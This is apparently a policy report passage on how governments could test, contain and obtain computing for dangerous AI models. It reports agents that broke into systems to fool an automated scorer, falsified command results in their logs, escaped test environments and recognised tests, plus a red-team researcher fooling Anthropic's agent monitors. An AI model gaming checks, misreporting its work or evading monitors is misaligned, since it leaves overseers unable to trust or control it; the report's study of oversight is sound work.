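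| CAISSI's test of Fable 5's new safeguards | Part of the 18-day suspension | The safeguards were very strong, by Anthropic's account | Whether another way round existed |
| CAISSI and UK institute on Kimi K3 | At most 7 days | It hacked less well than the best models | Any danger other than hacking |
| METR and Redwood Research on the July break-in, first visit | 2 days | Very little with confidence | How much of the evidence was missing |
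| The same review, complete | 28 days, 6 of them on site | How the agents worked together, and why they attacked | How the behaviour arose in training |

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, which would let anyone download a copy. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the release and four days before that deadline. The institutes had already run the same tests on other models, which probably saved a good deal of time.

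One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best openly available Chinese model. Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, for any of the flaws, while the most capable models reached it for 20 on average. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best two models completed it in six and seven.

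The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it access to them. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. This helps a government decide whether a model is an emergency, because it shows whether the model adds much to what attackers can already get. Officials had no such comparison when they acted against Fable 5.

The evidence is also limited. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests, and the estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders. One success in ten attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the 41 flaws were a random sample, a model that could fully exploit 7 per cent of such flaws would still score zero about one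 time in 20. The institutes called the assessment preliminary and updated it on 12 August.

### Four weeks on the July break-in

OpenAI traced the break-in to its models on 20 July. OpenAI says it had already brought in outside help, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done on its own network and on Hugging Face's. On 29 July it agreed on a separate review of the models' behaviour with two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist, who started that evening. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three two-day visits and was published on 26 August.

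Getting the evidence caused much of the delay. The reviewers began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and wrote. OpenAI gave them roughly 200 more during the visit, and all 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board late on the last day. Their first draft warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they proposed a wider set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI took that option because rebuilding the full record would have taken much longer.

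After the second visit, OpenAI found that the transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then collected about 1,200 more, some of them duplicates, raising coverage to over 90 per cent. On the third visit the reviewers discovered that agents had falsified command results in their own logs in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. An earlier scan for deception had missed this. A government that demanded an answer on 1 August would have got one based on less than a third of the evidence, from people who didn't know that some of the logs were false.

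The complete review found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI limited the review to seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to Fortune (2026), the review also excluded a separate compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after the review period ended. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. METR took no payment for the work.

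The reviewers could not run the model mainly responsible, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. This was probably because OpenAI had halted all use of the model on 25 July to contain it. An agency could contain a model and still test it by keeping one isolated copy for testers, but it would have to guard that copy. METR has since called for outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then, METR had documented 44 cases of agents that defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

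There were also few people to read the results. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or more, so the reviewers had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing services. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the attackers. The agents made mistakes that the reviewers took some time to catch, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents had lied. But three people could not have finished the work in time without them. A government team would face the same choice, and might do better to use a model from a different developer.

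### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, could settle access and the decision standard before a model is released. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

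Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

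The Kimi K3 case suggests that 30 days is ample for standard hacking tests. It would be tight for investigating how a model behaves, since the July review took 28 days and covered one incident. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a developer could offer less. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It adds that the order provides no new money.

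A larger gap for emergencies like July's is that the order's access period runs up to a planned release, and OpenAI says it never meant to release the model that led the attack. Developers may, but need not, ask the government to assess models still under development. The test also covers only cyber ability, so it wouldn't address a model that helps people make biological weapons.

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). On 9 September a coalition asked the president to publish it, in a letter posted by the advocacy group ARI (2026). CBS News (2026) reported the next day that it was still secret. The government has good reason to hide the test questions, because developers could train a model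 on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on how long testing lasts or what follows a bad result. If hospitals and foreign governments knew those rules in advance, they could plan for a model's withdrawal.

The NSA both sets the standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this weakens the scheme, because no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. It proposes that the Pentagon appoint government-funded research centres, such as MITRE or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. The centres already work for the Pentagon, have secure buildings and staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers.

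Using a separate assessor would add a step, a drawback the proposal acknowledges but describes as manageable. In an emergency, having one agency do everything would avoid a handover, but the CDC's faulty COVID-19 test kit shows how much time can be lost when a single agency makes a mistake and no one else checks its work. The assessor would add little delay if it worked on the model at the same time as the NSA, as vaccine regulators did with developers in 2020, but this would work only if it already had access to the classified test.

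### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Some external auditors will soon be working inside the AI companies, before any emergency. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the president's AI task force met the companies and gave them until 31 December to hire the auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The standards on internal controls and the board reviews are due in January (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so the auditors may start work before the standards are ready.

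These auditors answer mainly to the companies that hire them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said each company's board would independently review the auditors' reports, but did not mention a report to the government, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). An auditor who already knows where a company keeps its models and logs could help in an emergency, but would currently need the company's permission to share that with an agency.

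Evaluators who work inside a company can examine things that outside testers don't have access to. METR (2026) describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI to test the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But METR thinks current models would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately.

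Anthropic and OpenAI made such arrangements longer-lasting in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

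Embedded evaluators would probably have shortened the July review. They would already have had contracts, accounts and contacts, which could have saved most of the nine days between OpenAI's discovery and the agreement. Reviewers could also have avoided writing two drafts from partial evidence if they had received the full transcripts on the first day. The new arrangements don't guarantee that, since an incident may fall outside an evaluator's agreed scope.

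Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a government regulator and can report to it at any time. METR's staff work for a non-profit, so a government would normally learn their findings when METR published them, unless it had arranged otherwise with METR and the company beforehand.

### Models that recognise a test

Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues describe, and faster access doesn't solve that problem. The July transcripts show that the agents read the published paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had succeeded. At least 20 per cent of the agents in the review clearly wanted to tamper with the transcripts. They were trying to get a better score and rarely reasoned about hiding from people, but a model that wanted to look harmless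 could use the same methods.

A clean result after a few days of testing is weak evidence about a model's rare behaviour, and more testing may add little if the model can recognise tests. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. Testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If the model recognised 95 per cent of the runs as tests and behaved well in all of those, they would need about 60,000. If it recognised every test, no number of runs would be enough.

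An alarming test result is much more reliable than a reassuring one. If a model writes a working exploit, testers know it has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, it may be holding back, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. To find out which, testers have to build more realistic settings, read the model's reasoning and store the logs where the model can't alter them. An agency that hasn't made these preparations can justify switching a model off after a day of testing, but it will need much longer to establish that the model is safe to switch back on.

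## What legal powers could contain an AI system, and how quickly would they work?

A day of testing may justify switching a model off, but only an official with legal authority can order whoever controls the model to do it. In December 2026, officials in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China all had powers they could use for this, but legislators wrote very few of those powers with a stolen or runaway model in mind.

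### The United States

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Export controls require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to foreigners. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes the two rules that probably made the order possible. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation.

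Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. According to Just Security, those letters dealt with particular customers, and the breadth of the June order was unprecedented. It covered every foreign national in the world.

The rule on foreigners took the models offline for Americans too because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. An AI company may know a user's email address, payment card and rough location, but none of these establishes nationality. Many requests also arrive through other companies' products, such as a sales platform or coding tool that passes its users' questions to the model. Greenberg Traurig warned customers that foreign employees' use of such tools might count as a deemed export. A wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, so a company that can't check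 nationality has a strong reason to shut everyone out.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as goods with serial numbers that inspectors can track. This is a good argument about models that people can copy, but it fits Fable 5 less well, because Anthropic ran the model as a service and could turn it off within hours.

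Lawyers disagree about whether the order was lawful. Lawfare called the legal framework "facially plausible", while an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether using a model counts as an export. The rules cover the "release" of technology, but a user sees only a model's answers. Commerce could have argued that some answers contain controlled technology, which is released when the answer reaches the user. However, the letter named the models and did not say which controlled items they might produce. If Commerce meant to cover future answers, that would also have been hard to defend, because it had earlier said that potential access is not a release.

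The essay suggests that Commerce could instead have put the models on its list of controlled items. The department can do this quickly. In January 2020 it used a fast-track entry, effective immediately, to control AI software that analyses satellite images.

It is also unclear which section of the law Commerce used. Just Security's lawyers, who did not have the letter, pointed to the department's power over exports that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Heal Security, a minor site, reports in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* that the letter cited a different section of the Export Control Reform Act, on emerging technologies. That section allows interim controls by letter on technologies that several departments have identified through a joint process. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export-control bureau, told a House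 committee that the order had no interagency review and needed none (S&P Global, 2026). If Heal Security is right, a court might ask when the departments had identified this technology. Commerce could perhaps point to its 2018 notice that listed AI as a candidate.

A company would struggle to get that question before a court. The Act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims. An administrative appeal goes to the under secretary in charge of export controls, who in June was Kessler. Anthropic's practical remedy was to negotiate. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had found the safeguards good enough for "certain trusted partners". So Commerce can loosen such an order one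 customer at a time, at its own discretion.

The president has wider powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president can declare a national emergency and, on the same day, block transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The threat has to come wholly or largely from abroad, so the Act would suit an emergency in which a foreign state had stolen a model and was running it on rented American servers. It would be poorly suited to one in which an American company's prototype had escaped from an American data centre.

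Companies can challenge these orders in court, sometimes quickly. The Act exempts "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption to block the first attempt to ban TikTok. An AI developer would probably argue that a chatbot's answers are informational materials too. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests judges won't accept every new use of it.

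The United States has no federal statute designed to shut down an AI system. California's and New York's laws require reports, President Trump's June order on testing disclaims any mandatory licensing, and the "kill switch" proposed in Congress in July was only a bill. Just Security's lawyers think that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private, one-off directives to use. Such a directive would have suited the July break-in poorly, because a ban on foreign nationals would have kept OpenAI's foreign engineers from helping shut the model down.

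### The European Union

The EU has a law written for general-purpose models, the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a model's developer (Article 91) and evaluate the model through the developer's programming interface or source code (Article 92). It can then request that the developer reduce a risk, or restrict the sale of the model, withdraw it or recall it (Article 93). A developer that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

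The EU procedure is much slower than an American letter. The Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests anything, and the developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond, though the Commission can shorten that period in urgent cases. A developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but it stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. In the one case so far that resembles an emergency, the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies in December, more than four months after the incidents.

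The law leaves two gaps for emergencies. Like the Act's reporting duty, these powers probably don't cover prototypes not yet on the market, such as OpenAI's internal model. Article 93 applies to developers but not to the cloud companies that host their models.

European data-protection law has worked faster. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing urgency. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and restored it on 28 April, after making changes the authority had asked for. The order covered only one country and depended on a privacy complaint, which a regulator would not always have in an AI safety emergency. The timing was similar to that of the June order, with a shutdown in about a day and several weeks of negotiation before the service returned.

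### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute cannot issue binding orders, so ministers would have to rely on general emergency law. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the monarch, on ministers' advice, to make emergency regulations. A senior minister can make them alone if involving the monarch would cause serious delay. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do, including closing a business or seizing and destroying property, but courts can strike them down. They lapse seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval they lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones.

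In principle, a minister could order every British data centre to disconnect a customer within hours, but only if an emergency is happening or about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing law is too slow or too weak. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as a threat of serious damage to human welfare, to the environment or, through war or terrorism, to security. An AI system that was disrupting hospitals or banks would qualify. The theft of model weights by a foreign spy might not, at least until someone used them. Ministers did not use these powers even for COVID-19, so nobody knows how long drafting and approval would take.

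The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, addresses data centres more directly. As introduced, it would regulate most data centres of one megawatt or more and require them to give notice of a serious incident within 24 hours. It would also let a minister direct regulated companies to act when a compromise of their systems threatens national security. That wording fits an AI system that has hacked into a data centre, but it less clearly covers a paying customer who runs a stolen model on systems that have not been compromised.

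### China

China has the most developed emergency rules for AI, though they deal mostly with lesser harms. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued a guide that applies the same four phases to generative AI services. It sorts incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including model tampering and hidden backdoors. The guide is meant for the companies that run the services, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

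In China, rules in force since August 2023 let regulators order a company to suspend a public AI service in serious cases. The Cybersecurity Law also lets the authorities restrict network traffic in a particular area, with the State Council's approval, to protect national security or public order. A company can ask for a review or go to court, but it normally has to obey in the meantime. Since November 2025, most network operators in China have had four hours to report a significant cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. New York's deadline for AI developers will be 72 hours.

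The main proposal for extending these rules to catastrophic AI risk comes from the same paper. Six researchers, most of them at Chinese universities, first circulated it in November 2025. It defines a catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Regulators would require developers to test their own frontier models for dangerous capabilities and to set out in advance which results would trigger which safety measures. The paper compares these requirements to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, which suggests they would do little to contain a system already out of control. They could still shorten the decision stage of a response, since officials and developers would have agreed beforehand on what counts as dangerous.

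| | Who decides | What they can order | How soon | How a company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US export-control letter** | Commerce Department | A developer or other exporter to stop giving foreigners access without a licence | Same day | Appeal within Commerce; mainly constitutional claims in court |
| **US emergency economic powers** | President | Anyone under US jurisdiction to stop transactions with a foreign interest | Same day | Federal court, which can block the order |
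| **EU AI Act** | European Commission | A developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the market | Weeks to months | General Court; the decision usually stands meanwhile |
| **UK emergency regulations** | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Almost anyone in the UK to do almost anything proportionate | Possibly hours; untested for AI | Parliament can refuse approval; courts can strike them down |
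| **Chinese rules** | Internet regulators; State Council for network restrictions | A company to suspend a service; network operators to cut traffic | Probably hours | Review or lawsuit; the order usually stands meanwhile |

### What an order has to achieve

An order contains a model only if its recipients can find every copy. Even when one company controls a model, there are backups, versions saved during training and newer models built from it, in addition to the copy customers use. OpenAI needed nine days to find the last known copy from the model family involved in July, even with full access to its own computers. An order that names one model but not its derivatives could miss the most dangerous one.

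The government then has to learn who hosts the copies, because large developers also sell their models through cloud companies. Greenberg Traurig advised customers in June to check whether any provider was still routing requests to the suspended models, and to look for software that switched to them automatically when another model failed. Containment can take longer if a model keeps running through one of these routes after its developer has reported it shut down.

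Cloud companies usually know who rents their chips but not what the customers run on them. To find where stolen weights were running, investigators would have to rely on billing records, network traffic and intelligence. If an AI system had copied itself onto hacked computers, the owners might not know. There is a precedent for removing software in such cases. In April 2021 a federal court let the FBI remotely remove hackers' software from hundreds of privately owned American servers without asking the owners first. That was about five weeks after Microsoft had revealed the flaw the hackers were using, and a program that can copy itself could spread widely in that time.

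The companies hosting copies of the system must also act at about the same time, because a system that works against its overseers could move when the first copy is shut down. An order to the developer does not bind a cloud company in another country. A government would need a separate order under its own law for each host, and a request to each foreign government involved. Drafting the orders in advance would help, but someone would still have to add the hosts' names.

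If officials don't know how far an incident has spread, they may shut down too much, a risk that Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) describes as "excessive system-wide suspension".

Finally, an order should require the company to keep one isolated copy of the model and the logs for investigators, because deleting the model, though the surest way to stop it, would destroy evidence. US federal law already gives investigators a fast way to do part of this. An agency can, without a judge's approval, send a cloud or communications company a letter that obliges it to keep existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order.

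### Models that anyone can download

These powers depend on somebody controlling the copies of a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, officials can tell websites to remove the file and cloud companies to stop selling access. That would probably deter casual users, but copies people have already downloaded would remain. American export rules mostly exclude software and technology that are already public, so the power Commerce used in June would probably no longer apply after publication.

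An order to delete a model is much less likely to succeed when many people hold copies. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has an independent 99 per cent chance of finding and deleting its copy. If only the developer and two cloud companies hold copies, the chance that all three succeed is about 97 per cent (0.99³). With 500 holders, it falls below 1 per cent (0.99⁵⁰⁰). A public model would have far more holders, including some with no intention of complying.

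An order to contain an open-weight model can only work before the weights are published. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3, for example, came out four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. If the testers had found the model to be more dangerous, their governments would have had four days to act and no authority over Moonshot, a Chinese company. Only China could have ordered it to keep the weights private. Somani and colleagues add that anyone can modify an openly available model with little oversight, so a government may not learn that a dangerous version exists.

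Containment of a public model then comes down to protecting its possible targets, for example by repairing the software flaws that it can exploit.

### What companies and governments are supposed to do

Three documents divide the work between companies and governments, in quite different ways.

| | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| **RAND (July 2025)** | Lead on a shared definition and warning signs; track compute; consider mandatory reporting; protect whistleblowers | Set rules for escalation and practise them; prepare rapid, flexible containment |
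| **Transformative Futures Institute (May 2026)** | Order shutdowns across whole sectors; divide networks; control compute; agree on joint shutdowns with other countries | Install automatic cut-offs, isolated test areas, speed limits on AI decisions and human checkpoints |
| **US agencies (October 2026)** | Receive notifications | Carry out all ten recommended practices |

RAND's report, by Somani and colleagues, leaves containment mainly to developers. It warns that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. This makes early detection important, and most of governments' tasks are in that area. The report recommends that governments consider mandatory reporting, but it does not recommend that they acquire the power to shut systems down.

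Gruetzemacher, writing for the Transformative Futures Institute, an American research organisation, gives governments much more to do. His framework has three classes of response:

- **Class 0** affects at most one data centre, and the developer can usually handle it alone.
- **Class 1** closes groups of data centres or cloud regions, cuts parts of the network or disables robots.
- **Class 2** shuts down power or industrial production and could harm billions of people. It requires near-certainty about the threat and approval at the highest political level.

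He proposes that officials move up a class only when the incident is doing about as much damage as the response would. For a threatened harm, they would also have to allow for the chance of a false alarm. In an invented example, if a Class 1 shutdown would cost $10 billion and officials thought the alarm had a 20 per cent chance of being real, the shutdown would have to prevent at least $50 billion in damage to be worthwhile. If better evidence raised that chance to 80 per cent, the threshold would drop to $12.5 billion, so officials could decide sooner.

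Legal powers are most limited for Class 1. The June order and all of the EU's Article 93 apply to a single company and its own model, which is roughly Class 0. To close a cloud region that many customers share, American officials would have to stretch laws written for other purposes. Britain's emergency regulations would probably allow it, as would China's laws. The framework calls for giving national regulators this authority in advance, and for agreements under which several countries shut systems down simultaneously. Gruetzemacher admits that the boundaries between classes are unclear and that he has not worked out the international part. Without that part, he says, a country could manage a widely spread system only by violating other countries' sovereignty.

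The most recent and most practical document is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published in October by NIST (the standards institute that houses CAISSI), NSA and CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The agencies call AI "super intelligence", the US government's current term. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. The July break-in clearly qualifies. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent, because the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed.

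Several of the recommended practices would have helped in July. Companies should limit agents to intended channels of communication, whereas OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in a shared software store. Companies should also give outsiders a way to report incidents, which Hugging Face would have needed if it had known which company to call. They should map in advance every route by which an agent could copy model weights, build the means to cut an agent off quickly, and verify that containment holds before restarting a system. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), the guidance also recommends that executives be personally involved in decisions to pause or resume.

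The agencies warn companies not to rely only on AI systems to watch other AI systems, but Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because there is too much data for people to read. CyberScoop reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. No government could issue orders for that many, so companies would have to contain most of them themselves.

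"Notify government" is the ninth practice and, like the others, it is voluntary. The agencies also describe the trigger inconsistently. The guidance covers incidents whether or not they affect anyone outside the company, while the NSA's press release (2026) refers to actions "with real-world impacts". A company that didn't want to report an escape it had caught internally could cite the press release. The guidance doesn't commit any agency to act once a company has reported an incident. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the questions for future work.

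## How quickly could a government get the computing power it needs?

An agency that wants to run a dangerous model itself needs chips as well as a copy of the weights. It can reassign machines the state already controls, get private capacity by agreement or order, or build a new data centre. In March 2020 the United States pooled public and private supercomputers, and researchers were using them about two weeks after the idea was first raised. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre to date took four months, so building one only helps with a later emergency.

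### The computing consortium of March 2020

The COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium gave scientists free time on some of the world's most powerful computers. Brase, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *The Covid-19 High-Performance Computing Consortium*, describe how it started. They helped run it, so they had an interest in its success, but they are open about its weaknesses.

| March 2020 | Step |
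|---|---|
| 11–12 | IBM starts discussing the idea with other supercomputer operators |
| 14–15 | IBM consults the Energy Department's laboratories |
| 17 | IBM's research director takes the plan to Michael Kratsios, then US chief technology officer |
| 19 | Organisers arrange to use the National Science Foundation's system for handling applications |
| 22 | The White House announces the consortium |
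| 24 | A research team submits the first proposal |
| 26 | The first project starts |

The consortium's members agreed to a short statement of intent rather than signing formal contracts with one another. They would provide machines and staff for free, take part at their own risk and not try to influence one another. The organisers also didn't have to build an application system, because they could use the National Science Foundation's, which already handled nearly 2,000 requests for computer time a year. Setting up researchers' accounts was the only step that required a signed agreement. The organisers expected it to cause delays, but it typically took a day or two.

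The founders included IBM, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, NASA and the Energy Department. According to insideHPC, the consortium had 16 systems at launch with 34,000 graphics processors, a kind of chip also used to run AI models. Within several months it had 43 members in several countries and more than 50,000 graphics processors.

Scientists from many organisations reviewed the proposals. They considered how much each project might help the COVID-19 response, whether its method was feasible, whether it needed a supercomputer, how much computing it would use and how experienced the team was. A second group, drawn from the members that supplied machines, matched approved projects to computers. The consortium received 100 proposals by 9 May and eventually supported more than 115 projects.

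By the end of 2021 those projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products. A University of Tennessee team found three approved drugs that made the live virus less infectious in laboratory tests. A Duke University team simulated air flow through a ventilator shared between patients and used the results to apply for emergency approval.

Brase and colleagues nevertheless call the direct, near-term effect on the pandemic "mixed". Projects closest to patient care did least well. Brase and colleagues suggest that these teams had less experience with supercomputers, struggled to get patient data and had too few links to front-line medicine. Getting computing power to researchers within days did not solve those problems.

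The consortium's informality would be a weakness in an AI emergency. Without contracts, it could support only open, publishable research, which would rule out work on stolen weights or an unreleased model. The members' interests would also differ. Google and Microsoft had no stake in the virus, but a government might need to test one of their own models, or one that they host for another company.

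### The plan for a permanent reserve

A 2021 White House blueprint, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve*, proposed a permanent version of the consortium. One of its models was the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, under which airlines commit aircraft that the US military can use in a crisis.

The government would pay public computing centres to install extra capacity, which they would use for ordinary work in normal times. In an emergency, they would give the reserve a much larger share of their machines. A programme office would write the criteria for activation, and a separate federal body would approve them. The office could also ask that body to activate the reserve for an event that met none of the criteria. The office would hold at least one exercise a year.

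The blueprint estimated that the office would cost $2 million a year, shared software $2 million, and extra computing capacity 20 per cent of an agency's yearly spending on computing. For an agency that spends $100 million a year on computing, the extra capacity would cost $20 million, which is most of the total.

The National Science and Technology Council wanted the reserve to cover sensitive work such as cybersecurity. But users' proposals would still have to include a plan to publish their results, data and code, which would be a bad rule for testing a dangerous model. The government's call for ideas had drawn only seven responses. In one, the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise warned that an emergency might disable the reserve's machines. That could easily happen if an AI system had broken into the data centres that housed them.

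Nearly three years later, the reserve had a pilot office but was "not yet an operational entity", according to Cohen and Patel's *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (2024). In August 2024 they gathered 20 experts, mostly from government, to discuss how the reserve would respond to a huge leak of liquefied gas in the Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. The experts had not settled how large a crisis should be to activate the reserve, or whether it should help emergency managers directly or only support research.

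The experts thought agencies could solve the technical problems of sharing machines fairly quickly, but that legal authority would be much harder to get. Cohen and Patel report that an agency can take months to get permission to share its resources, even in a crisis, and may need legislation or an order from above. The consortium avoided much of this in 2020 because its members were volunteers supporting open research.

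NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, lists a workshop in March 2025 as the pilot office's latest activity. There is no sign that the reserve has machines it could call on.

A different scheme, the National AI Research Resource, does supply AI computing to American researchers. It began as a pilot in January 2024, and GovCIO Media's *NSF Moves to Establish Permanent National AI Research Hub* reported that the National Science Foundation was looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre. The scheme is meant for ordinary research, but it already connects users with providers, as an emergency scheme would have to.

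Britain arranged permission in advance. In 2023, ministers promised the body that became the AI Security Institute priority access to Isambard-AI, a new public supercomputer in Bristol.

### Ordering chips and cloud capacity

If companies don't volunteer computing power, the US government can use the Defense Production Act. The Act's priority power covers both services and materials, so an agency could put a priority rating on an order for cloud computing or chips, as the government did for vaccine supplies in 2020.

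The government could get cloud capacity much faster than new chips. A rated order for chips moves the government up the manufacturer's queue, but the agency still has to wait for delivery, install the chips and find electricity for them. Most advanced chips also come from Taiwan, where an American rating has no legal force. A rated order for cloud time gives the agency machines that are already running, though the company may have to move other customers off them. Suppliers normally have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order, but in an emergency, Commerce Department rules let the agency require an answer in as little as six hours.

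The legal conditions could be awkward to meet for a small order, because the president has to find that the material is scarce, and an agency that wanted 1,000 chips for a week could probably rent them. The power makes more sense if the whole industry is short of capacity or if providers refuse to host a dangerous model.

The government can't use the Act to take over a data centre. The original 1950 law let it requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The government still has to pay for what it orders under the priority power.

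The Act was also at risk of lapsing in 2026. It has lapsed at least twice in 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991, which included the whole Gulf War, and again in late 2025. Unless Congress renews it, it may lapse again on 11 December 2026. That expiry date comes from the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft of the stopgap funding law.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) notes that a few provisions never expire, including one that protects companies from liability for obeying an order under the Act. Haynes Boone says that during a lapse, agencies can arguably keep placing rated orders under rated contracts signed beforehand. An agency that already had a standing contract for emergency cloud time, with a priority rating, could therefore keep using it during a lapse.

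The bill that a House committee approved in April would extend the Act to September 2031 but narrow it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president could use priority orders only for a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. For an AI emergency, the president would normally need to declare a national emergency, which can be done in a day. Officials could no longer quietly order capacity while still working out whether an alarm was real.

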